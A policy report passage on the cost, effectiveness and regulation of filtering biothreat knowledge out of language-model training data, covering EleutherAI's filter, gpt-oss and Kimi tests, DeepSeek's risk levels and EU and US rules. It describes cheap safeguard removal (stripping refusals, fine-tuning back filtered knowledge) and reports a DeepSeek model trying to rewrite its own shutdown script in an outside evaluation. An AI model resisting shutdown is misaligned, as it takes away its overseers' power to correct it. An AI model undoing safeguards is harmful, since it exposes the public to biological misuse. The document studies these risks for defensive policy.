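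Much of the work was choosing the questions. Academics and consultants mapped how an attack might proceed, then chose subjects that were relevant to each stage but not dangerous to publish. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because honest users need it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to US export controls. A four-person laboratory would struggle to buy this judgment even with $61,000, because it would have to know which experts to hire and whether to trust their advice.

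EleutherAI got all of this for free, and so can anyone else. This is the clearest example so far of a shared safeguard saving a developer money. But WMDP covers only proxies for dangerous knowledge. To build a filter for truly dangerous material, specialists would have to write labels from scratch under tighter security, and nobody has published what that would cost.

Proving that a filter works is also expensive, because the hazardous documents it misses are much harder to find than its false alarms. A developer can estimate the share of false alarms by having someone read a few hundred flagged pages. Llama's labels imply that about 3.9 million of EleutherAI's flagged pretraining documents contained proxy knowledge. If the blocklist missed another 2% of that number, about 80,000 hazardous documents would remain among the 375 million it passed, or about one in 4,700. Someone who read 500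 of the passed documents would most likely find no hazardous ones.

The alternative is to train models and see what they know, as EleutherAI did under its $476,000 computing contract. The models it released required four pretraining runs and eight annealing runs, totaling 2.4 trillion tokens. That comes to about 68,000 chip-hours, which would cost $187,000 at October's price for completed rentals. The rest of the contract presumably paid for trial runs, idle time or a higher hourly rate.

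A developer who wanted to repeat the experiment would need to train at least one matching model on unfiltered data, which doubles the cost of training. That adds $1.6 million for the larger model. Using smaller models doesn't help much, because very small ones have too little knowledge of dangerous biology for a test to detect the loss. Comparing two annealing mixes on one pretrained model would cost only about $4,000 per mix at EleutherAI's scale, but filtering that starts so late has little effect. A published experiment spares other developers this expense if their corpus and model are similar enough for the result to apply.

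EleutherAI gives no figure for salaries. If two engineers on $150,000 a year spent three months building and testing a filter, their pay would come to $75,000, about seven times the cost of all the computing the filter needed. The $75,000 is a guess, but even if it were several times too high, salaries would still cost more than computing.

For a model of EleutherAI's size, shared materials would cut the cost of filtering from perhaps $190,000 to about $10,000 and some staff time. The higher figure includes the biology questions, one unfiltered twin, the engineers and the filter's own computing. Few small developers would ever have spent $190,000 on filtering, so most wouldn't actually save that much. The better argument for sharing is that without it, most of them would spend nothing and release an unfiltered model.

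### Who pretrains, and who adapts

All of this applies only to developers who pretrain. Nobody appears to have counted how many small developers do, but the available evidence suggests few. *Olmo 3* compares its main model with only two fully open models from outside Ai2, the multilingual Apertus and one from the research group LLM360. That comparison covers only large models whose makers publish everything, so it misses companies that pretrain smaller models or keep their data private. Still, pretraining at this scale takes more than a handful of people. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* credits 18 people whose main role was working on the base model.

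Adapting another developer's model is much cheaper, and larger firms do it too. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen to make a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, one of the open-weight models in the *Olmo 3* comparison.

What a developer can use depends on where it starts:

- **A developer that pretrains on its own mix of data** can use a published filter. It saves the cost of building one but still pays to run it.
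- **A developer that pretrains on a standard corpus** would do better with a filtered version, because somebody else has already paid for the run. If ten groups each filtered the same 6 trillion tokens, they would spend $860,000 between them, where one corpus maker could have spent $86,000. They would still need the filter for any text they added.
- **A developer that fine-tunes another firm's model** needs a filtered base model, and can use a filter only on its own fine-tuning data.

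Developers who fine-tune are probably the largest group, and they have the fewest options. EleutherAI's filtered models are not competitive with others of similar size, and they were trained on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, which is shorter than most scientific papers. A start-up can download a much better unfiltered model for free, so using a filtered one currently saves it no money and would make its product worse.

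Making a competitive filtered base model from scratch would cost millions, and the model would need further work before people wanted to use it. After releasing the first version of Olmo 3, Ai2 continued one reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. That one improvement took about 113,000 chip-hours, which would cost $309,000 at October's price.

Persuading a group that already pretrains good open models to filter its next one would be far cheaper. The extra computing would cost around $86,000 on the figures above, or less with better code, and everyone who fine-tuned the model would benefit. This would be one of the best ways for a funder to spend money on helping small developers, though the group would have to accept that the model might be worse at biology.

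### Costs that sharing doesn't remove

A shared filter rarely suits another developer's data perfectly. A developer working in Arabic or Chinese would need new labelled examples, which it could get by translating the roughly 74,000 original documents in the classifier's training set. Doing this with a model like Llama 3.3 70B should take about as much compute as the rewriting did, or perhaps $1,500 per language at the speeds assumed above. Machine translations won't resemble ordinary web pages in the new language, however, so someone who knows both the language and the biology has to check the filter's results on real pages. At five minutes a page, 500 pages would take a specialist about 42 hours. Code and synthetic text need similar checks.

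Each new model also needs testing. The WMDP-Bio questions are free and take little time to run. Simulating an attack is also cheap, since Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of reversing the filter below $100. A developer that skipped these tests would be relying on results from a different model, and would not notice if a new batch of synthetic textbooks had reintroduced the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep out.

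Lost business is the hardest cost to estimate. A company whose model performs poorly on virology will find it harder to sell to vaccine makers, diagnostic laboratories and perhaps hospitals. A shared filter would not reduce this loss, and a crude one could increase it by removing a lot of ordinary biomedical text, as EleutherAI's filter did. There are no published figures for this loss, but losing one $50,000 contract would cost a small firm more than the shared filter saved it in computing.

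A developer could win back some of this business by fine-tuning a private copy of its filtered model on virology papers for a vaccine company. The computing would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most. The copy might not perform quite as well as a model trained on the papers from the start, and the customer would have to keep the weights secure.

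## Does filtering one model help while unfiltered rivals can be downloaded?

A developer that filters virology out of its training data may lose customers who need that knowledge, and may reasonably ask what anyone gains in return. Someone determined to misuse a model can choose any model that can be downloaded, and will presumably take the most capable one whose safeguards are missing or easy to remove. If a good unfiltered model is available, another developer's filter may not hinder that person at all.

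### Only as strong as the weakest capable model

Economists traditionally add up what each person contributes to a public good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules also matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides:

amount available = min(x₁, x₂, … , xₙ)

Each x is one member's contribution. A sea wall works this way if each landowner builds one stretch, because the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

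Suppose four developers have released open-weight models, and an attacker needs one that scores at least 70 out of 100 for general capability. The scores are hypothetical. Retraining a small filtered model costs about $50 and removing refusals costs about $0.20, roughly as in the earlier tampering experiments.

| Developer | Capability | Safeguard | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Filtered data | $50 |
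| B | 85 | Filtered data | $50 |
| C | 80 | Refusal training only | $0.20 |
| D | 40 | Filtered data | $50 |

Three of the models are capable enough, so the protection they give together is

min($50, $50, $0.20) = $0.20

If A raised its figure to $5,000, the answer would still be $0.20, but the answer would rise to $50 if C had filtered its data. D's filter makes no difference because the attacker has no use for D's model.

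C cannot recall its model, so filtering the next version won't protect anyone from the one already released. A and B's filters still have some effect, because an attacker who wants a capability of 90 has to pay $50 or settle for 80.

The strict weakest-link rule probably exaggerates the problem. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats it as the extreme case of "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones also count. Open models seem to fit this broader description better, since not every malicious user will compare all the available models. Hardware also limits the choice. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Someone who wants to work privately on a home computer needs a much smaller model, so the weakest link for them is the best unfiltered model that fits on it.

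### Marginal risk

Developers can defend a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what is already available:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack over some period is 2% with existing models, and releasing a new one would raise it to 2.1%. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, and the absolute risk after the release is 2.1%. Marginal risk is the right measure of this one release's effect, because withholding the model can't remove the original 2%.

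But ten developers could each add 0.1 points in turn, raising the total to 3% without any of them taking a large step. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in their study of gpt-oss and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

That study, which Wallace and colleagues published on 5 August 2025, shows how a company can use marginal risk in a release decision. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's risk policy, a model with High capability in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

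The team imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. It made a version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests and had extra training in biology with a web browser. The team ran four of its own biology tests on this version, covering practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in protocols, troubleshooting and the stages of making a biological threat, and SecureBio ran four more.

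The closed model in the comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two were about equal on average.

The open rivals were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. With a browser, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model on SecureBio's tests. It also clearly beat all three rivals at troubleshooting. But without a browser or the hostile training, gpt-oss had an open rival that scored as well or nearly as well on most tests.

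Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of open models but would not significantly advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The comparison may have overestimated or underestimated what gpt-oss added. The team did not fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. It also did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, which it acknowledged might have produced a more capable model. Most of the tests were also harmless proxies.

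The method is still useful, but the result is out of date. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks, though it was far behind them in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot put its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

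These scores suggest how far the baseline has moved, though they don't measure biology. Releasing gpt-oss today would probably add almost nothing to the risk. A far more dangerous model than gpt-oss could also pass OpenAI's second question now, as long as it was no better at biology than the best open model already released.

### Moonshot's filter

Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's annealing data and security tasks from its reinforcement learning before releasing the weights. It kept the general coding tasks. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that, and traced the skill to those two sources.

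It then gave the model an internal test in which an agent must write a working attack on recently disclosed flaws. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still does better on this test than Kimi K3. O'Brien's worry that companies trust filtering too much seems to apply here.

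Rathi and Radford's results would lead one to expect a small effect from a filter applied so late. Hacking also draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Biology may be easier to filter because more of it consists of specific experimental facts, but Moonshot's comparison covers only hacking, as does the official assessment of the previous model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

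AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a generous baseline for measuring marginal risk, because the company behind a closed model can screen requests and close accounts, so an equally capable open model still gives an attacker something new. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a closed model, but it checked the open rivals separately.

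Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same kind of comparison. Biology scores with and without filtering, from Mistral for Large 4 or from Amazon for Ergo, would be more informative than a general assurance about training data.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers chemical and biological risks, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights.

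*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek tests every model it might release openly, and that it runs these tests without the guardrails of its online service. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI in November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

In each area of risk, DeepSeek places a model in one of three levels:

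| Level | Capability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin |

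If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Filtering biology out of the training data would be one way to remove such capabilities, but DeepSeek would have to retrain a finished model.

The policy accounts for marginal risk because its levels depend on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes a model that is very good at dangerous biology, DeepSeek can release a slightly weaker one as L1. But if the makers of the strongest open models all filtered out dangerous biology, an unfiltered DeepSeek model would be more likely to reach L2 and need the committee's approval. One company's filter can therefore make another company's rules stricter without any agreement between them. DeepSeek, whose own staff make up the committee, decides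 how much stricter its rules become.

### Why filter anyway?

The weakest-link argument is about the total risk in the world, but a developer is also responsible for its own product. If somebody uses a developer's model in an attack, it is a poor excuse that another model would have worked as well. Customers and funders are likely to see it that way, and regulators may too. This is a good reason for a developer to filter, but it doesn't show that filtering makes an attack less likely.

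A stronger reply is that somebody has to go first. Under the weakest-link rule, the level of protection rises for everyone only when the last company joins. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested how people behave under different rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As theory predicts, participants left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

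Building a biothreat filter is close to a best-shot problem, because once one group publishes a good filter, others can copy it. Using the filter is closer to a weakest-link problem. If the experiments are a guide, developers will be reluctant to build a filter but more willing to use one that already exists. That would be a reason to pay a few specialists to build it.

The experiments may not be a good guide, though. A developer that skips the filter keeps its virology customers and bears only a tiny share of the harm from an attack. One such company with a strong model could undo much of the benefit. A developer can also adopt a weak filter for appearances, and AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. A common standard would therefore have to specify test results as well as the use of a filter.

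Filtering helps most in a model that would otherwise advance the open frontier. In the example above, if A had released its model with refusal training alone, attackers would have gained a capability of 90 for $0.20. With the filter, they have to pay more or use C's weaker model until somebody releases an unfiltered model as good as A's. If that takes six months, defenders have six more months to prepare other defenses. Filtering also slows the build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

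Shared tools make a common standard cheaper, but most of the developers who need the savings don't make the models that matter most. Moonshot and DeepSeek could presumably afford their own filters and biologists. They are more likely to hold back because they worry about losing business or doubt the benefit. A free filter would ease the worry about lost business only if it was precise enough to keep ordinary medical text in the training data.

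### Small developers rarely set the frontier

Most small developers are in D's position. Their general-purpose models are weaker than the best free ones, so an attacker has little reason to use them, filtered or not. If every small developer filtered its next language model but the largest companies did not, the risk of a biological attack would probably change very little. The objection therefore seems correct for ordinary chatbots.

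The objection that unfiltered rivals make filtering pointless is weaker for specialised models. A company with only a handful of staff could produce the best open model for virology by fine-tuning a strong base model on virology papers, so what it puts in its fine-tuning data matters a good deal. Academic and nonprofit groups make some of the leading biological foundation models, so their choices also affect the frontier. However, filtering has proved easy to reverse in those models.

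Small developers may have more influence as users of other companies' models. Models built on a filtered base model also lack the filtered knowledge, at least until someone adds it back. Large developers compete to have others build on their models, so if enough small developers asked for filtered versions, a company like Moonshot would have a commercial reason to filter out biology data from the start of pretraining.

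## Which biosecurity rules and expectations could filtering satisfy?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States appears to require small developers to keep biothreat knowledge out of their models. Such a law would give them a strong reason to ask for filtered models. The largest developers of open-weight models do have biosecurity duties in Europe, and Congress is considering more. Filtering training data would help developers meet only some of these duties.

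### The European Union's two lines

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models by how much computation their training took. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Article 51 of the Act currently sets a second threshold at 10²⁵. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", which includes serious threats to public health and safety. The Commission can also put an equally capable model in this category if its training took less computation.

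A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds must document it for the authorities, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties concerns biological misuse. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two and, if they are based outside the EU, don't have to appoint a representative there.

The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model without payment, and the weights and architecture are public. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out. A developer who restricts a model to researchers as a precaution can therefore face more paperwork than one who releases it to everybody.

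No part of the exemption applies to models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires every developer of such a model, open or closed, to test it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. A developer can comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by showing that another approach is adequate.

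The code's safety chapter comes closest to this report's subject. Measure 5.1 lists filtering training data as an example of a mitigation and requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. A developer who publishes weights therefore can't rely on a safeguard that works only on a hosted service.

### What it costs to reach a threshold

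EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-weight model took 3.14 × 10²² operations to train:

10²⁵ ÷ (3.14 × 10²²) ≈ 318

It is thus about 320 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and also below the lower one. The table compares it with Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model, which took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations. The costs assume EleutherAI's training speed and October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour.

| Line (operations) | Where it applies | EleutherAI's model | Ai2's model | Computing cost of reaching it |
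|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU, general-purpose model | 3 times below | 12 times above | $136,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU, presumed systemic risk | 318 times below | 9 times below | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | State laws in California, New York and Illinois; the FRONTIER bill | 3,185 times below | 87 times below | $136 million |

A university laboratory could cross the first threshold, but a developer that spends $14 million on one training run is not small. Few small developers pretrain models, and those that only fine-tune are even less likely to have duties. The European Commission treats them as providers only if their fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For Ai2's model, that would be about 3.8 × 10²³ operations, or $520,000. Training the same model on as much text as EleutherAI used in its attack would take about 1/6,500 of that computation. A company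 could therefore turn a strong open model into a virology specialist for less than $100 in computing without taking on any duties under this rule.

Biological foundation models also fall outside the usual test because they generate proteins or DNA instead of language, images or video. This holds even for models well above the lower compute threshold, such as the largest ESM3 model, which took about 10²⁴ operations to train, and Evo 2, which took roughly twice as many. The EU rules therefore apply least to the models over which academic groups have the most influence.

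### American laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under California's SB 53, a developer above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model. A developer above the threshold with less revenue has to publish only a high-level report.

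SB 53 requires the developer to describe whether and how it assesses and mitigates risk, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but it doesn't set standards for what the developer discloses. A company could presumably comply by reporting truthfully that it filters nothing. New York's RAISE Act differs mainly in its details, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California's deadlines depend on how serious the incident is, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS.

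Congress has three major AI proposals before it, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). FRONTIER prescribes the least of the three. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal safety standards, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

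The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would spare small developers most of its duties. Those duties would apply only to "large" developers, which are above the 10²⁶ line, have earned more than $50 million over three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so these amounts may change.

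The bill could unintentionally cover small developers. When someone fine-tunes an existing model, the bill counts the computation from the original training run, but it doesn't clearly state whether a start-up that fine-tunes a model above the computation threshold becomes a frontier developer itself. Even if so, the start-up would be far from "large" and would only have to meet basic transparency and incident-reporting requirements. Exempting developers who add little computation, as the EU's one-third rule does, would fix this.

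The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger problem for filtering. It covers help with a biological weapon only when that help "is not publicly available", and it excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere. A data filter removes published documents, so much of the information it keeps from the model falls outside the definition. Personal help with planning or troubleshooting would count, but filtering is less effective at preventing it. A developer would need better evidence than a model's low score on a test about published papers to show that filtering reduces this risk.

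A draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) uses a different definition, which would make tamper resistance central. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public health. The definition has no compute threshold, so it could include a small specialised model that becomes dangerous after cheap fine-tuning. Filtering that made such fine-tuning harder might therefore affect whether the law applied to the model.

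### Expectations without a statute

Companies have also made voluntary commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. These policies typically require the company to add safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of ability, such as being able to give meaningful help with biological weapons. Most of the twelve are large firms, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and small developers have no obligation to adopt similar policies.

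The US government has its own review of frontier models, but Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that it exempts open-weight models made by American companies. The review is supposedly voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that it works like a licensing system without a basis in law. In August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so a small developer who wanted to meet the same standard couldn't find out what it was.

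Funders, hosts and customers can ask for more than the law requires. A foundation can make filtering a condition of a grant, and a hospital can ask about biosecurity before it buys. Governments can do the same when they buy. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a federal framework proposed by OpenAI that would include a check on what agencies buy, but warns that the necessary evaluation methods don't exist yet. These requests usually appear in private contracts, so they are hard to count.

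A shared filter is probably most useful to a small developer when dealing with grant officers and hospital buyers. Like the developer, they are unlikely to have a biosecurity specialist, and they may accept a well-known filter with published results where a regulator would want more. Expectations for biological models could also grow. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND recommends protecting biological tools and datasets, and giving verified scientists access to the data that is easiest to misuse. RAND's lead author is particularly concerned about open tools and data from universities and research institutes.

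### Six duties

The table shows whether and how a filter helps meet the duties that recur in these rules. Articles are from the EU's AI Act, measures and commitments are from the safety chapter of the EU's code, and sections are from the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Duty | Clause | What a data filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Article 55(1)(a) and (b); section 4(a)(2)(B) and (C) | Nothing by itself, because the developer still has to test the model |
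| Mitigate risk | Article 55(1)(b); Measure 5.1 | Helps with biology, and could satisfy the duty if tests of the finished model are good enough |
| Show that the mitigation survives modification | Measure 5.1; sections 2(20) and 4(a)(2)(E) | Helps, but doesn't satisfy the duty without tampering tests |
| Monitor use | Measure 3.5 | Nothing |
| Report incidents | Article 55(1)(c); section 4(a)(2)(H) | Nothing |
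| Control access | Article 55(1)(d); Commitment 6; section 4(a)(2)(G) | Nothing directly, though a filtered model has less to protect |

Releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" under section 2(20) of the FRONTIER Act, which calls for its own risk assessment. A separate assessment makes sense because a regulator can learn little about what a downloader could do from a test run with the company's classifiers switched on. Neither section 2(20) nor section 4(a)(2)(E) requires a test of whether mitigations survive fine-tuning. But section 4(a)(2)(E) calls for a third-party assessment of the mitigations' effectiveness, and a competent assessor of an open model would try to remove them.

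Open-weight developers can monitor the use of a hosted copy and set up a channel for reports from the public, but they can't observe private copies. They can therefore report only the incidents they hear about. If a law required continuous monitoring of every copy, no open-weight developer could comply, however well it had filtered the data.

Access control is less of a problem because the rules mostly apply to unreleased weights. Section 4(a)(2)(G) covers "nonpublic model weights", and the EU code's Commitment 6 exempts a model that is less capable than one already available for download. Developers who keep a virology adapter or an unfiltered version of the model in-house would still need to secure it.

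The code also requires developers to assess risks outside biology, mainly hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and a biothreat filter does not reduce these.

### Arguing that a model can't do it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. A developer can argue that a model is safe because classifiers monitor its users or because it reliably refuses dangerous requests. An argument from inability is simpler, because if the model can't help make a biological weapon, its developer doesn't need to know who is using it or whether it still refuses.

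That suits open-weight models, because it is the one argument that could still hold on a private copy. But "can't" has to cover everything a downloader might reasonably do. The claim needs a limit, such as "an attacker with $10,000 of computing and a graduate degree in biology could not get significantly more help from this model than from a search engine". The developer then has to show several things:

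- Specialists have identified the tasks that an attacker would need help with, and the tests represent those tasks well.
- The model fails the tests after someone has removed its refusals and given it good tools.
- It still fails after fine-tuning on suitable data up to the stated budget, with the best of several attacks counting.
- It still fails when the prompt contains relevant papers.

EleutherAI's results support only part of such an argument. The strongly filtered model scored 24.4% on 1,076 fill-in questions, where chance is 25%. By the usual 95% standard, its true score could be as high as about 26.5%. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, so the filtered one could have kept up to

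(26.5 − 25) / (36.3 − 25) ≈ 13%

of the unfiltered model's above-chance score without the test revealing it. This is good evidence that the model can't recall most of the facts tested. But its score rose under fine-tuning, and it could answer questions when the text was in the prompt. The last two requirements therefore fail for the facts tested, and nobody tested the model on realistic tasks.

EleutherAI's models might still be safe to publish because they are weak. For most small developers, this is a stronger inability argument than filtering. The EU allows a similar argument. A developer whose model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP training-compute threshold can tell the European Commission that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for another reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. A biology filter alone probably wouldn't persuade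 the Commission, since the same model might be excellent at hacking.

A developer who uses a shared filter still needs to test its own model to make an inability argument, because the filter's published results apply to one corpus and one model size and may not hold for others. The developer can reuse the work that doesn't depend on the model, including the list of dangerous tasks, the test questions and the attack code, which saves most of the effort of developing tests.

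Developers who fine-tune a tested base model have a better claim to lighter testing. METR (2025) publishes a free template for a safety framework, based mainly on the EU code, with a section on "similarly safe or safer models". Under that section, a developer can rely on the assessment of an earlier model if the new one is no more capable and doesn't differ in ways that affect the risk. A start-up that adapted a filtered base model to contract law could run a few quick tests and refer to the original assessment for the rest, but one that trained it on virology papers would need a full assessment. Most small developers have no legal need for this route, but a funder could reasonably accept the same reasoning.

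### Do biosecurity rules protect large firms?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that safety rules protect large companies from competitors who can't afford to comply. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Mike Masnick (Techdirt, 2026) accepts that testing matters but fears a legal mandate would turn it into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could manage.

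Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects this charge. In a July 2026 Anthropic post, he opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models developed by start-ups and universities. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argues more generally that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

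Many of the participants have money at stake. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and would gain if open rivals became harder to release. Nvidia, which sells the chips that people run open models on, organised an industry letter against restricting those models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days late, after the press had reported their absence. Knowing these motives resolves little, so it is more useful to look at whom the rules bind.

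On that evidence, the charge is weak for small developers today. The state laws and the July FRONTIER text apply above a compute threshold that costs about $136 million to reach. Section 3(f) of FRONTIER would let the regulator raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, and would require a review at least every two years. Without increases, a threshold would gradually cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. However, the rules would not cover a dangerous model trained with little compute.

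Critics have a stronger argument about medium-sized companies and about rules that don't exist yet. A company that spends $15 million on a training run can cross the EU's upper threshold and face roughly the same duties as Google, with a fraction of the staff. A definition like the one in the Warner bill could cover small developers directly. Some duties can also exclude open models, whatever the developer's size. Amodei objects that developers can't monitor or withdraw open weights, and a law that required them to do either would in effect ban open weights.

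A free shared filter reduces the cost of mitigation, but compliance also requires testing, audits, lawyers and someone to correspond with the regulator. METR's template and free tampering tests would save a small developer more of that work than a filter would. The industry letter calls for government investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, according to PPC Land. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators might also help, if the government paid for the tests.

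Filtering could also change which rules are reasonable. If open developers had no safeguard that still worked after a model was downloaded, worried legislators would have little choice but to restrict the release of weights. A safeguard that remains partly effective lets them set a test that an open model can pass.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) suggests giving leading laboratories relief from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly release capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. Small developers would then have strong base models that others had paid to test. The proposal would help biosecurity most if the evaluators also tried fine-tuning the models before approving them.

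### When a free filter becomes compulsory

A free filter could also create a new burden for developers. Section 4(a)(2)(A) of FRONTIER would require large developers to build "widely-accepted" best practices into their frameworks. Once most developers use the same filter, auditors and customers may start asking the others why they don't. Even without new legislation, a hospital could create this pressure by requiring the filter by name on its purchasing form.

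The filter would be a poor choice for some developers. EleutherAI's filter discards a lot of ordinary medicine, works only on English text and is of no use for a protein model. A group building a model for vaccine research might have good reasons to keep virology in the data and control access to the weights instead. Whoever maintained the filter would also decide which biology other people's models could learn, without the public hearings a regulator would have to hold.

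The opposite danger is that people trust the filter too much. A customer who sees only the label "trained on filtered data" can't tell whether the developer used the strong version of EleutherAI's filter, used the extra-weak one, or filtered only during annealing. The customer also can't tell how well the filtering worked. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, still solved 81% of the hacking tasks after the company filtered its later training data.

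Regulators could reduce both problems by specifying a result, such as a maximum score on realistic biological tasks after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, and letting each developer decide how to achieve it. A shared filter would then be one option among several, and a developer with a weak model could pass without any filter. The test questions would have to stay private, because developers could otherwise remove only the documents needed to answer them and leave equally dangerous ones in. Someone with biosecurity expertise would need to write the questions, protect them and replace them as models improved. Developers would need to share this work too, because no small developer could do it alone.
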